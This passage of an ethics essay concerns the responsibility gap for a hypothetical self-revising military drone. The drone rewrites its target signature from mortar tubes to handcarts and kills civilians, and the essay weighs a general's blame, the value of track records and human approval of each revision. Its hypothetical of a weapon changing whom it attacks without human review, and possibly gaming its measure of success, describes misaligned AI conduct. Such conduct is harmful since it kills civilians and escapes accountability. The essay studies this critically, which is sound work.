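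Most of the choices that made people responsible for the vet's death no longer apply to the signature in use. The drone collected the new examples itself, a fall in mortar fire served as the label, and the officers had tested only an earlier signature, which the drone had since replaced.

Matthias illustrates this kind of learning with lifts in an office tower that keep adjusting to the movements of the people inside. Because the lifts learn by trial and error while in use, mistakes are unavoidable. The drone also learns from its mistakes, but they kill people instead of delaying them.

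Simpson and Müller tentatively suggest that engineers and operators remain responsible for a system as long as it cannot revise the goals its programmers gave it. By that standard they are still responsible for the drone, because its goal is to stop mortar fire, as before. But in practice the signature determines whom the drone attacks. Changing it from tubes to handcarts kept the official goal the same but put a different group of people under attack.

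People who deny that there is a gap can reply that the general was culpable for fielding the drone at all, knowing that it would rewrite its own signature and having no way to test the result. That is like handing a learner the car keys, and it does not matter that nobody foresaw the handcarts. The reply is convincing in this example because the drone's measure of success was also bad. Mortar fire might decrease if the drone frightened everyone off the roads.

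The reply is much weaker if the weapon has a good record. Suppose three years of independent checks show that a drone with a fixed signature kills five civilians in every 100 strikes, because fighters soon learn to avoid matching it, while a self-revising drone kills one. Fielding the fixed version would then look careless. If the self-revising drone kills the two farmers, the general has still chosen the safer weapon and may have done nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller could accept that nobody is to blame and still defend the weapon, but they would then be arguing that the gap is tolerable rather than denying that it exists.

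A good record is also weak evidence about the next revision. Five safe updates on an empty stretch of front give little reason to expect that a sixth, made after refugees arrive, will be safe. The general has evidence that the learning process has worked before, but no evidence about the signature the drone is using today.

Armies trust human soldiers on similar evidence. A patrol also changes its ideas about who looks suspicious, and few people would say this makes deploying soldiers negligent. But a soldier who shoots a man for pushing a handcart can explain the decision and stand trial for it. The drone can do neither, so unless the general takes on the responsibility the soldier would have had, nobody is responsible.

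If the general was wrong to release the drone, it was wrong on the day of release, whether the drone later killed 40 civilians or none. Drunk driving is likewise a crime even when the driver gets home safely. By the same reasoning, an army would have to punish officers for fielding a self-revising weapon before it had harmed anyone. If the army waits for a disaster, it treats the deaths as the offence, even though the general did not foresee them.

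Competition may further reduce the general's blame. Sparrow expects that once one country has weapons that can fight without human oversight, every other country will have a powerful incentive to get them too. If a general's only alternative is to lose the position, some of the responsibility moves to the politicians and planners who left no other option.

An army could avoid much of this difficulty by saving every revised signature and having an officer test and approve it before the drone uses it. Investigators could then trace each death to a signature that a particular person had approved. The delay would sacrifice some of the speed that made learning useful. A team could test a new signature each month on recent video from the front, but if the drone produced one every ten minutes, the officer would become another moral crumple zone, with time only to agree.
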